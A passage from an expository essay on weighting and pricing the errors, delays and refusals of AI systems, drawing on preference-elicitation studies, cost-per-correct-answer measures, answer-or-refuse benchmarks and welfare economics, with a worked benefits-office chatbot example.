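This inequality makes a flat cut through the space of possible weights, and the program discards any weights that violate it, such as those of someone who cared only about disadvantaged communities. If the person answers "too close to call", the program keeps only the weights near the cut. It allows a small margin so that a mistaken answer on a near-tie doesn't remove the person's true weights.

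For the next question, the program finds a central point among the remaining weights and makes up two results that those central weights rate as equal, so the answer cuts the set of remaining weights roughly through the middle. It also makes the two results differ in the direction where the weights are least certain.

If the remaining space is still too large after 30 questions, the program starts a second phase. It generates millions of possible results, has the respondent sort a small random sample of them by comparing pairs, and uses that order to discard results outside the sample that cannot be the best. It repeats this until few are left. The last remaining result gives the weights because, on the scale the program uses, the best result's six values are in the same proportions as the respondent's weights.

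Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the second phase ends within a bounded expected number of questions and, if the answers are accurate, comes within a chosen distance of the true weights. They also explain why they assume a simple form of utility. They prove that if they assumed only that more of each good thing is no worse, the number of questions needed to find the best result could grow exponentially with the number of attributes, even for two people. In simulations, the combined method used fewer questions than either phase alone. It used about as many as the best rival method and had 30% less error when answers were noisy.

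### What the heart-transplant respondents said

Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the questions. They answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. As before, dividing each attribute's average weight by that attribute's range gives the trade-off rates. One more life-year per donor heart counted about as much as 4 more percentage points of survival on the waiting list.

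Everyone then answered ten more randomly chosen questions to test the weights. A person's learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. The figure rises to 91.2% if the model counts as right whenever it scores the chosen option no more than 0.1 below the other. This allowance is generous, because option B in the table leads by only about 0.08 under the average weights. Someone with those weights who chose A would therefore count as agreeing with the model, even though A has 692 more deaths a year on the waiting list.

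Thirteen respondents had also explained some of their choices in words, and Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models could use these explanations to predict better. On this group's questions, the linear model was right 82.3% of the time. The best language-model method, which also had access to the linear model's weights and prediction, reached 79.2%. Without the weights and prediction, the three language models scored between 64.6% and 73.1%. With ten questions per person, the linear model got 107 of 130 answers right and the best language-model method got 103. That difference is too small to show that the linear model predicts better, but the explanations did not visibly improve the predictions.

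These test questions also had the same form as the ones that produced the weights. If choosing makes people overweight the most prominent attribute, it does so in both sets, so the accuracy figure can't reveal the bias.

Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy on data from January to March 2019 to maximise the resulting utility. They simulated the rest of the year.

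| Policy | Life-years per donor heart | Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | Miles per heart | Utility | Share of best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US practice | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.308 | 0.66 |
| Most life-years first | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.430 | 0.92 |
| Trained on the weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.441 | 0.95 |
| Perfect foresight | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 0.466 | 1.00 |

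The 0.95 means that the trained policy achieved 95% of the utility available to a planner who knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. That utility was calculated using weights derived from the 26 people's answers, so the figure measures how well the policy optimized for those weights, and it could be just as high if the weights were wrong.

Giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years achieved about nine tenths of the improvement over current practice, and did not require asking anyone about trade-offs. The weights mainly helped raise transplant rates for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients, at a small loss of life-years. The second-largest weight, on waiting-list survival, hardly affected the comparison because all four policies had survival rates between 87.3% and 87.6%.

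The ratios also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 0.2 to every utility would not change anyone's preferences, the order of the policies, or the gaps between their utilities, but it would raise current practice from 0.66 to 0.76 of the best possible utility.

The study suggests that some people can answer about 40 questions like these, and that simple weights then predict most of their further choices. It can't supply weights for American heart transplants, partly because 14 of the 26 respondents had doctorates and 15 lived in the Northeast. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and they may have found the trade-offs harder or more objectionable. Even for people like the respondents, the averages are rough. Given the spread of answers, the average weight is 0.37 give or take 0.07 on life-years and 0.28 give or take 0.08 on survival, so it's uncertain which is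 larger.

### Weighting a benchmark by conjoint analysis

*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes using people's choices to set the weights in a benchmark, much as choices can reveal what people want from a transplant system. Stakeholders would choose between descriptions of systems. An analyst would then estimate part-worths, the value stakeholders place on each level of each metric, and use them to weight the metrics. The paper contains no experiment, so readers can judge only its formulas.

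Waggoner calculates a metric's weight by adding up the part-worths of all its levels. This is flawed because choices reveal only the differences between part-worths. An analyst can add 10 to every part-worth of one metric without changing any predicted choice, so the weights depend on where someone decides to set zero. Waggoner mentions that a convention is needed but doesn't specify one. Under one common convention, the part-worths of each metric add up to zero, so every metric gets the same weight whatever the survey finds.

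If the worst level is set to zero instead, the sum of the part-worths depends on how many levels the survey showed. In the benefits office, the swing from 8% to 2% wrong answers is worth 47 points and the swing in referrals is worth 42. Suppose the survey shows only the best and worst levels of referrals, so their part-worths add up to 42.

| Levels of wrong answers shown | Part-worths | Sum | Sum relative to referrals | Best minus worst |
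|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, 2% | 0, 47 | 47 | 1.1 | 47 |
| 8%, 5%, 2% | 0, 23.5, 47 | 70.5 | 1.7 | 47 |
| 8%, 6.5%, 5%, 3.5%, 2% | 0, 11.75, 23.5, 35.25, 47 | 117.5 | 2.8 | 47 |

People's preferences are the same in every row, but the weight on wrong answers more than doubles. The last column fixes this by subtracting the worst level's part-worth from the best level's, which cancels any added constant and ignores the levels in between. The result is a swing weight, so the benchmark has to score each metric over the range used in the survey.

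Waggoner's weights also change over time. One part of the update rule pulls them towards the latest survey. Another part responds to the model's own scores. With the loss function the paper suggests, it lowers the weight of metrics on which the model scores above its average and raises the weight of those on which it scores below. This keeps one metric from dominating, but it can move the weights away from what stakeholders asked for.

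### Language models in place of stakeholders

Asking people is slow, and some researchers have a language model answer instead. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this to find ethically important test cases for autonomous systems such as power grids and rescue drones. One statistical model predicts measurable results, such as cost and the share of power that reaches underserved areas. A second learns stakeholders' preferences from GPT-4o, which compares two results at a time according to written instructions. Parashar explained the choice in MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, saying that people who judge hundreds or thousands of scenarios get tired and become inconsistent.

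The method found up to twice as many high-scoring test cases as competing methods. But the researchers wrote both the instructions and the formula for the scores, so this shows that the search works, not whether any stakeholder would agree with the results. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the trade-off to apply. For the power grid, they told it to prefer the result that better served priority areas, or the cheaper one if the two were within 0.5 of each other.

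That rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose three results have priority scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and costs of 3, 2 and 1. The second beats the first because it is cheaper and their scores are close, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because their scores are far apart. No utility function can represent these preferences, although the method assumes that stakeholders have one.

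Parashar and colleagues recruited no stakeholders. Their one comparison with human data used an old survey of travel between Sydney and Melbourne. They gave GPT-4o the details of 12 travellers, then asked it which of two simulated travellers was more likely to fly. The simulated travellers it picked resembled the survey's air travellers in travel time and party size, but their waiting time averaged 86.9, compared with 46.5 in the survey. The researchers say this is because their simulator produced long waits too often. The comparison doesn't test whether the model answers a question as a particular person would. MIT News reports that a user study is still to come.

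*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, which repeated six published choice experiments from political science, on subjects such as immigration and housing, with five language models. For each original respondent, a model received that person's demographic details and the choices that person had faced. Overall, the models picked each attribute level about as often as people did, and they often got the direction of an effect right. But no model passed the test for reproducing individuals' choices. Errors in effect size often exceeded 5 percentage points, about as large as a typical effect in such experiments. Results for subgroups were worse, and changing the model often changed an estimate by more than sampling error would explain.

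A trade-off rate depends on the size of effects. A model can correctly predict that people dislike both wrong answers and referrals and still estimate the rate at 1 or at 10, which would lead the office to choose C or A, respectively. Hung and colleagues used cheaper models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may do better. But the published results may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models look more accurate than they are. Hung and colleagues suggest using models for pilot runs, which the office could do to find confusing questions before it takes up managers' time.

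### Answers that change

People don't always give the same answer to the same question either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that answers on controversial cases changed around 10% to 18% of the time over ten sessions.

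The answers changed more when some differences between the patients favored one and some favored the other. This is a problem for adaptive methods, which look for pairs that score equally under the current weights, because the most informative questions are then likely to be the ones people answer least reliably. If someone gives an unrepresentative answer one time in ten, 40 answers will include four unrepresentative ones on average, and the chance of having none is about 1.5%. When Zilberstein and colleagues simulated noisy answers, the error in their weights stayed below 0.35 even at the highest noise level, but the target was 0.05.

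Some changes in people's answers may be improvements. A manager who has never compared wrong answers with referrals may form a trade-off rate only while answering. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logit model to each person's answers in each session and found that some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time. These people may have worked out what mattered, or they may have been tired and wanted a shortcut, and their choices alone don't show which. The office can ask managers to explain a changed answer. It can also start with practice questions and information about what happens to misinformed claimants, so that managers do less of their learning during the questions that count.

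A few extra questions can catch many of the remaining problems. The office can ask managers to choose between B and D, where D is worse on every attribute, to see whether they are reading the figures. It can repeat a question later with the two systems in the opposite order. It can also check whether trade-off rates are consistent. If one point of wrong answers is worth 3.4 points of referrals, and one point of referrals is worth 12 seconds of waiting, then one point of wrong answers should be worth about 41 seconds. A manager who says 20 seconds has to revise at least one of the three answers, and should decide which.

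The office should be more reluctant to exclude people who fail such checks. Of the 1,410 participants in the kidney study, 1,227 passed the attention checks and fewer than a third remained in the analysis, mostly because the others did not complete three sessions. If the managers who deal with the angriest claimants are also too busy to finish 40 questions, excluding them will change the weights. A shorter questionnaire or an interview would keep them in.

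## Putting a price on errors, delays and refusals

A manager who says that one wrong answer is as bad as 3.4 referrals has given the office a trade-off rate. If the office also knows what a referral costs, it can express wrong answers, referrals and waiting in dollars and add them to the supplier's bill. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, do this by calculating an expected loss per question:

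loss = C + λ_L L + λ_E P(error) + λ_A P(refusal)

In this formula, C is the supplier's charge (not system C) and L is the waiting time in seconds. The three λs are the prices of a second's wait, an error and a refusal. At the benefits office, a refusal means a referral. The office prefers the system with the lowest loss.

Each price is a point of indifference. The price of error, for example, is the sum at which the person setting it is indifferent between one error and losing that money. The office can ask a manager whether preventing one wrong answer is worth $5, then whether it is worth $50, and narrow the gap until the manager doesn't mind either way. (People may demand more to put up with an error than they would pay to prevent it, which is why economists distinguish compensating from equivalent variation.)

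Suppose the office prices a referral at $6, made up of $5 for ten minutes of staff time and $1 for the claimant's delay. It prices a wrong answer at $20 and waiting at $0.005 a second, or $18 an hour.

| System | Supplier's charge | Waiting | Referrals | Wrong answers | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.40 | $1.90 |
| B | $0.04 | $0.05 | $0.48 | $0.80 | **$1.37** |
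| C | $0.01 | $0.015 | $0.12 | $1.60 | $1.745 |

Over 10,000 questions, B's expected loss is $3,750 less than C's and $5,300 less than A's.

The managers don't have to be sure that a wrong answer costs $20, because B is the best choice at any figure between about $10.63 and $46.50. Before counting errors, B costs 42.5 cents more per question than C. It gives 4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, so the two are equally good when a wrong answer costs 0.425/0.04, or about $10.63. Below that, C is best. A costs 93 cents more per question than B and prevents another 2 wrong answers per 100, so those two are equally good at 0.93/0.02, or $46.50. Above that, A is best. On errors and referrals alone, the limits were 1.5 and 6 referrals per wrong answer, or $9 and $36 at $6 per referral. Including cost and waiting time raises them to $10.63 and $46.50.

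A manager who can't say exactly what a wrong answer costs may still be confident that the cost is between $11 and $46.

### The same weights in dollars

These prices imply the swing weights the managers used earlier. Multiplying each price by its attribute's range gives the value of a swing from worst to best, and dividing that value by the total for all attributes gives the weight.

| Attribute | Range | Price | Value of the swing | Weight |
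|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 8% to 2% | $20 each | $1.20 | 0.47 |
| Referrals | 20% to 2% | $6 each | $1.08 | 0.42 |
| Cost | $0.10 to $0.01 | $1 per dollar | $0.09 | 0.04 |
| Waiting time | 40 to 3 seconds | $0.005 a second | $0.185 | 0.07 |
| Total | | | $2.555 | 1.00 |

One point on the 100-point score is worth about 2.6 cents, and B's 14.7-point lead over C is the same as its 37.5-cent advantage.

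Unlike weights, prices don't depend on the range of values being compared. When an analyst added system E, with 20% wrong answers, to the weighted score without adjusting the weights, C overtook B. In dollars, E's expected loss is $4.145, and adding E doesn't change the other three systems' losses.

The formula is still an additive score, so it can also go wrong when the value of one attribute depends on the level of another.

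### When errors differ in severity

The $20 price of a wrong answer is an average. Suppose the office prices the three levels of its severity scale at $1 (no loss), $28 (late payment) and $300 (permanent loss), and that they make up 80%, 15% and 5% of wrong answers. The average is then $0.80 + $4.20 + $15 = $20, and $15 of that comes from the 5% of wrong answers that cause permanent loss.

A single price therefore works only if every system makes about the same mix of errors. If 1% of C's wrong answers were at level 3 and 84% at level 1, the average price of its errors would be about $8, and its expected loss would fall to $0.79. C would then beat B, although its error rate would still be 8%. To detect such a difference, the office needs enough wrong answers and has to mark them by severity. In a test of 500 questions, B would give about 20 wrong answers, only one of them at level 3.

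### Where a price of error comes from

One way to price an error is by the cost of correcting it. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models security teams' use of language models, assumes that after a wrong answer the operator redoes the whole task by hand and loses some extra time to rework. At the benefits office, ten minutes of staff time plus a 20% rework penalty comes to $6, and at that price the office should buy C.

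This method is reasonable when an employee checks every answer and catches every mistake. But claimants receive the chatbot's answers directly and may act on them. The difference between $6 and $20 is the office's estimate of the harm from mistakes that nobody catches in time.

Another way is to look at what organisations pay when they are sued. Zellinger and Thomson do this for medical diagnosis, multiplying the average payout by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. They round the average malpractice payout up to $500,000. About two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error. A doctor faces a claim about once every 13.5 years, which they take to be once in 100,000 diagnoses, and they assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. By Bayes' theorem,

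price of error = $500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = $333

They describe the estimate as about $1,000, but their own figures give $333. The result also depends on the assumed error rate of one diagnosis in 100, which they adapted from an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. With an error rate of one in 300, the price would be $1,000. The calculation also applies the average payout to every claim, although some claims end without payment.

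Both figures leave out most of the people harmed. On these assumptions, only one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, and the other 1,499 add nothing to the price. Many of those errors may do no harm, but some do. *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate by the UK's National Audit Office that only 4% of patients who experience harm make a negligence claim. If the other 96% suffered as much as those who claim, the total harm would be 25 times the harm to claimants, but they probably suffered less on average. American patients may also sue more or less often than British ones, so multiplying $333 by 25 would be too crude. But a price based on payouts is only a proxy for harm, because it would fall if a government made it harder to sue, even if no patient were better off.

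*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for pricing the failures of deployed language models, makes the same objection to prices based on an operator's liability. Under such prices, a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no legal claim. The paper proposes counting the damage to everyone affected, including the time people lose correcting a mistake. When an error only moves money from one party to another, it would count the net damage. For example, if a wrong answer leads the office to overpay a claimant by $100, the claimant gains what the office loses, so the net damage is the work and distress of recovering the money.

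### Harms that the office does not want to price

Abbas and colleagues estimate the expected cost of each kind of failure and add these costs together, but only where a price is defensible. For other harms, such as severe clinical errors, they set a maximum probability and leave the harm out of the sum. By default, they also do this for harms to people who did not accept the risk and harms that can be priced only by assumption. They want the limit to hold for each affected group, since a low average can hide a high failure rate for speakers of one language.

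Losing a benefit for good could well belong in that group. If the office leaves level 3 errors out of the price, the average wrong answer costs $5, and C has the lowest loss, at $0.545 compared with $0.77 for B. With the original mix of errors, level 3 errors affect 0.1% of questions under A, 0.2% under B and 0.4% under C, so the office would choose B if it limited them to 0.3% and C if it limited them to 0.5%. The office no longer has to price a claimant's permanent loss at $300, but it still has to decide how many such losses to accept, and it should explain that decision as openly as it would a price.

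Abbas and colleagues subtract costs from the value of correct answers, whereas Zellinger and Thomson only add up losses. Either method works, but the office shouldn't mix them. Its $20 figure is how much worse a wrong answer is than a right one, so it already includes the value of the right answer the claimant didn't get. If the office also credited each system with $2 per right answer, it would count that loss twice.

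### When a more accurate model is worth paying for

Zellinger and Thomson used their formula to examine when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are worth their extra cost. They compared three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) with three non-reasoning models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B), all since superseded. They took 500 questions at each of three difficulty levels from MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and used the hardest 500 for the main comparison. For each answer, they recorded whether it was correct, what it cost at June 2025 prices and how long it took. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

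They then varied the price of an error from a hundredth of a cent to $10,000. In the abstract, introduction and conclusion, they say that reasoning models win once an error costs more than $0.01, if waiting is free. In the detailed results and chart, the threshold is $0.20. The higher figure fits their costs better. The break-even price is the extra cost per question divided by the share of questions on which the better model avoids an error. They put the cost of a query at between 1 and 10 cents, even for reasoning models. If a reasoning model costs an extra cent per question and avoids 30 errors per 100 questions, the break-even price is about 3 cents. If it costs 6 extra cents, the break-even price is 20 cents.

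The introduction and results also give different break-even prices of error when waiting costs $10 a minute, $10 in the introduction and $100 in the results. These discrepancies would matter to someone labelling millions of database records, where a mistake might cost a few cents. For work that people now do by hand, the first discrepancy hardly matters. A mistake that means redoing a five-minute task costs more than $0.20 if the worker earns more than $2.40 an hour.

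The main result comes from curves that average the three models in each group, but a buyer would choose the best model. Zellinger and Thomson's chart of the best individual model at each combination of prices is therefore more useful. In that chart, reasoning models are generally the best choice when an error costs more than $10 and waiting costs at most $5 a minute. The evidence comes from one mathematics benchmark whose questions may have been in the models' training data.

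Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model, because errors cost so much more than computing. That advice can fail, as the benefits office example shows. A makes the fewest errors, and its supplier charges only 6 cents more per question than B's. But A's extra referrals add 72 cents per question and its extra waiting adds 15 cents, so B is still the better choice at $20 per error.

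Zellinger and Thomson also tested cascades, in which a cheaper model answers first and passes the question to a stronger one only if it is unsure. When delays were priced at zero, using the strong model alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10, but one cascade remained better at error prices up to $10,000. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was relatively weak at mathematics but good at detecting its own errors. The same model also marked all the answers in the experiment, which may have inflated its results, though they think the effect was limited because it could see the correct answers when marking.

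### Cost per correct answer

Some evaluators avoid putting a price on errors by dividing cost by accuracy. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. Like Siraj and Barbati's resource use per completed task, this measure assumes that the user retries until an attempt succeeds and that attempts are independent.

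The cost-of-pass ratio implies a price for errors. A user whose attempt fails has to start again, so the implied price of a failure is the cost-of-pass itself. With referrals counted as failures, the office's averages give a price of 12.8 cents for A, 4.5 cents for B and 1.1 cents for C. C comes out well ahead because the calculation counts misleading a claimant as a loss of about one cent.

Abbas and colleagues show how cost per correct answer can mislead even when errors do no damage. One system answers 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request, and another answers 90% correctly at $0.10. The first costs 5 cents per correct answer and the second about 11 cents. But if a correct answer is worth $1, the first has a net value of $0.19 per request and the second $0.80.

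Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer multiple-choice science questions at random. Its cost-of-pass on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best model that wasn't guessing. The other models' figures include the cost of hiring a human expert when that is cheaper than using the model, as it always is for a question the model never gets right. A random guesser is right about a quarter of the time on every question, so its figure never includes the expert's cost. In practice, someone would need to know which guess was right. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding such guessers or charging for failed attempts, and acknowledge that their main results leave out the cost of checking answers.

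Zellinger and Thomson object to the assumption that attempts are independent. A model with 50% accuracy on a benchmark may get half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time, so retrying doesn't help. This is a good reason not to put a benchmark average into the formula. Suppose an attempt costs $0.10, and a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% of the time on the rest. Dividing the cost by the average accuracy of 50% gives $0.20 per correct answer, but the average cost-of-pass across the problems is $0.56.

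The objection is weaker against the definition, because Erol and colleagues measure the success rate separately for each problem and treat the cost as infinite when that rate is zero. For a given problem, repeated random samples from the same model and prompt can be independent. Cost-of-pass is then a sensible measure for work that can be checked cheaply and reliably, such as code that must pass a complete set of tests.

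### How falling prices move the break-even points

Erol and colleagues also tracked the lowest cost-of-pass available from any model or a human expert as new models came out between May 2024 and February 2025. In their fitted curves, this cost halved every 2.6 months on the MATH-500 benchmark and every 7.1 months on AIME mathematics exam problems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) converts these rates to 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold falls per year. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price per token at a given level of performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

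When computing is the only cost besides errors, the break-even price of an error falls in proportion to the price of computing. If all the models in Zellinger and Thomson's test became ten times cheaper, a break-even of $0.20 would become $0.02. At the benefits office, the same price cut would lower the break-even between B and C only from $10.63 to $9.95, and the one between A and B from $46.50 to $43.80. Most of the cost difference between those systems comes from referrals, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce what the staff cost. The office should recalculate when a supplier changes its prices, but a new version that refers fewer questions would affect its choice much more.

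### When to answer and when to refer

We can also use the same prices to decide which questions a system should answer. Suppose a system has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If it answers, the expected loss from error is (1 − p) × $20. If it refers the question, the loss is $6. It should therefore answer when (1 − p) × $20 is no more than $6, which means p is at least 70%. If a mistake would cost $300, the threshold rises to 98%. If a mistake would cost only $1, the system should always answer, because a referral costs more than the mistake.

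This rule also helps explain why B is the best of the three. Suppose A, B and C were one system at three levels of caution, and that cost and waiting time didn't matter. C answers 6 questions per 100 that B refers, and gets 2 of them right. That is 33%, well below the threshold, so referring them is better. B answers 12 that A refers, and gets 10 right. That is 83%, above the threshold, so A is too cautious.

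Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, build a benchmark around this kind of decision. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is now the cost of that particular error. Refusing a question that has an answer loses C_R points. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing is worth −C_R. A model should answer when

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C_R

Adding L to both sides and dividing by 1 + L gives

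p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

This is the office's rule with a different zero point. An error is worse than a right answer by 1 + L, and a refusal is worse by 1 + C_R. These differences correspond to the $20 and the $6.

The benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half come from 17 existing datasets and have answers. The other half lack necessary information or contain a false premise, and refusing one of these earns 1 point. To set L, Lei and colleagues showed language models four questions at a time and asked which would do the most harm, and which the least, if an ordinary adult relied on a wrong answer. They combined the choices into a scale for L with a median of 2 and a range from 0.07 to 105. As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71.

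That agreement supports the order of the questions more than the sizes of the costs. If judges pick one question as more harmful than another nine times out of ten, the fitted scale gives it about nine times the cost, whether they judge the harm to be slightly or a thousand times greater. The scale measures how consistently they choose, as coefficients in a choice experiment partly do. Six of the seven judging models were also among the 20 that the benchmark ranked.

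Lei and colleagues score each model on a measure called UtilityAUC. They plot the model's average utility as they keep more of its responses and replace the rest with refusals, then rescale the area under the curve so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Correct refusals | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
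| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more of the answerable questions correctly than GPT-5, but it also answered more of the questions it should have refused, and its utility was 0.005 lower. That gap is too small to make GPT-5 the better choice. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the highest score of all 20 models, refused many questions it could have answered, including one asking for the legal definition of hearsay, but it avoided more of the heavily penalized errors than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

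These results depend on two choices that a buyer might make differently. Half of the benchmark's questions require refusal, but every question in the benefits office's example has an answer, so the office would care less about Sol's weakness. Lei and colleagues also set C_R at 2, equal to the median error cost. This makes the threshold zero on an answerable question of median severity, so a model should guess however unsure it is. The ranking barely changed when they varied C_R between 0.5 and 4. It changed noticeably at values of 8 and above, where Sol rose because it makes few unnecessary refusals.

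A buyer may be able to improve these decisions through the instructions it gives the model. Lei and colleagues told four models to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. All four scored higher than without the instruction, and DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 0.61 to 0.73. A second instruction, which told the models to judge the consequences of an error for themselves, worked less consistently. Qwen3.7 Plus scored 0.77 with the first instruction but only 0.67 with the second, about the same as with no instruction.

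The benefits office would therefore do better to set its own threshold for each kind of question. It would also have to check the system's confidence against answers already marked right or wrong, because a 70% threshold is useful only if answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

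## Measuring what a change is worth to the people affected

The office's managers set the $20 price of a wrong answer, but the claimants are the ones who miss payments. An economist measures what a better system is worth to a claimant by looking for a sum of money that the claimant considers exactly as good as the improvement. There are two such sums, depending on whether the claimant starts with the better system or without it.

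### Two sums for one improvement

Suppose the office uses C and may switch to B. The compensating variation is the most a claimant would pay for the switch, since paying that amount would leave them as well off as before. The equivalent variation is the least the claimant would accept to stay with C, since receiving that amount would make them as well off as they would be with B.

Take a claimant whose utility is the natural logarithm of income, plus 0.1 if the office uses B. (No chatbot is likely to bring such a large benefit, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.) If the claimant's income is $20,000, the compensating variation (CV) solves

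ln(20,000 − CV) + 0.1 = ln(20,000)

so CV = 20,000 × (1 − e^−0.1), or about $1,903. The equivalent variation (EV) solves

ln(20,000 + EV) = ln(20,000) + 0.1

so EV = 20,000 × (e^0.1 − 1), or about $2,103. EV is larger because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has more of them, so it takes more dollars to match the benefit.

We find each sum by identifying two situations that the claimant considers equally good. This requires only the order of the claimant's preferences, not a unit of happiness. If we replace the utility function with another that keeps the same order, such as income × 1.105 with B and plain income without it, the two sums stay the same.

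Each sum also covers every attribute at once. B gives fewer wrong answers than C but is slower and refers more questions, and the claimant considers all of this when naming a single sum. This works even if the value of a quick reply depends on how often the replies are wrong.

The equivalent variation and the compensating variation are both changes in money-metric utility, which is the income a person would need under fixed reference conditions to be as well off as they are now. If the reference condition is having C, the claimant's money-metric utility rises from $20,000 to $22,103 when B replaces C, and this increase is the equivalent variation. If the reference condition is having B, it rises from $18,097 to $20,000, and this increase is the compensating variation.

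An office comparing several options with its present system should use the equivalent variation. Hammond (1994), in *Money Metric Measures of Individual and Social Welfare Allowing for Environmental Externalities*, explains that this measure is always higher for the change a person prefers, while the compensating variation may not be. Suppose someone with $100 to spend can have either half price on everything or a gift of $80. Half price is better because the $100 then buys what used to cost $200, while the gift brings the total to $180.

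| | Equivalent variation | Compensating variation |
|---|---|---|
| Half price on everything | **$100** | $50 |
| Gift of $80 | $80 | **$80** |

The compensating variation measures the value of each option after the change has happened, in dollars at the new prices. If the change halves prices, each of those dollars buys twice as much as before.

### Whose dollars count

The dollar amounts so far are for one person. Adding such amounts across people treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. Suppose a second person has an income of $100,000 and the same utility function.

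| Income | Gain in utility | Compensating variation | Equivalent variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.1 | $1,903 | $2,103 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | $9,516 | $10,517 |

Measured by compensating variation, the same gain in utility counts five times as much for a person on $100,000 as for a person on $20,000. If one system would bring this gain to four people on $20,000 and another would bring it to one person on $100,000, the totals are $7,613 for the first system and $9,516 for the second. The office would favour the second system, though it helps one richer person instead of four poorer ones. Hammond complains that too many economists have simply added up such sums, which treats a billionaire's slightly better wine as equal in value to a poor child's life-saving treatment.

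The bias is often smaller than in this example, where willingness to pay rises in proportion to income. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, note that in surveys it usually rises much more slowly. If it rose in proportion to the square root of income, the richer person's sum would be about 2.2 times the poorer person's.

One remedy is a distributional weight, which counts a poorer person's dollar for more. With weights of 1/income, each person's compensating variation comes to 0.095, so the office would favour the four. But those weights assume that a logarithm describes both people's utility and that a gain of 0.1 means the same to each. No one can check the second assumption by watching what people buy.

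Hammond proposes expressing the result as a uniform variation, the equal payment to everyone that would raise social welfare by as much as the change does. Suppose the two people in the table are the whole population and social welfare is the sum of their utilities. Giving either of them the better system then raises social welfare as much as giving each of them $1,728. Someone must still judge how much each person's gains count, but the result is a payment that a government could make.

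Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, suggest reporting the median as well as the mean. A few very high valuations can raise the mean a lot. If a change is worth $1,000 to each of 10 claimants and costs each of the other 90 claimants $50, the mean is a gain of $55 and the median is a loss of $50. The median can mislead too, because it is a gain of $1 when a change gives 51 people $1 each and costs 49 people $1,000 each. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey also warn that the average compensating variation can rank policies in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, so it is better suited to judging one change against the present situation than to finding the best of many.

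### Disputes about money metrics

Comparisons between people can depend on the reference prices. Suppose Ana buys 100 units of groceries and 10 hours of AI tutoring, Ben buys 150 units of groceries and no tutoring, and neither could be as well off for less money. Groceries cost $1 a unit. If the reference price of tutoring is $3 an hour, Ana's money-metric utility is $130 and Ben's is $150, so Ben seems better off. If it is $8 an hour, Ana's is $180 and she seems better off.

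Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, reply that the prices should come from an ethical theory and so need not be arbitrary. Market prices are one candidate when markets sell everything on the list, but health and political freedom have no market price. For these, economists can use equivalent income, the income at which a person would be as well off as they are now if the other attributes were at a reference level such as perfect health. The office could use "never misinformed about benefits" as its reference level. Someone would still have to defend that choice. The objection about arbitrariness doesn't affect comparisons for one person, though, because any fixed reference prices rank Ana's own options in the order she prefers.

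Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised a more damaging objection in 1988, when they showed that a total based on money metrics can reject transfers of goods from richer people to poorer ones. Suppose a richer person values their chatbot credits at $20, while a poorer person with the same tastes, who is short of food, would value them at only $2. Giving the credits to the poorer person lowers the total by $18. An office would reject the transfer even if it counted the poorer person's dollars five times.

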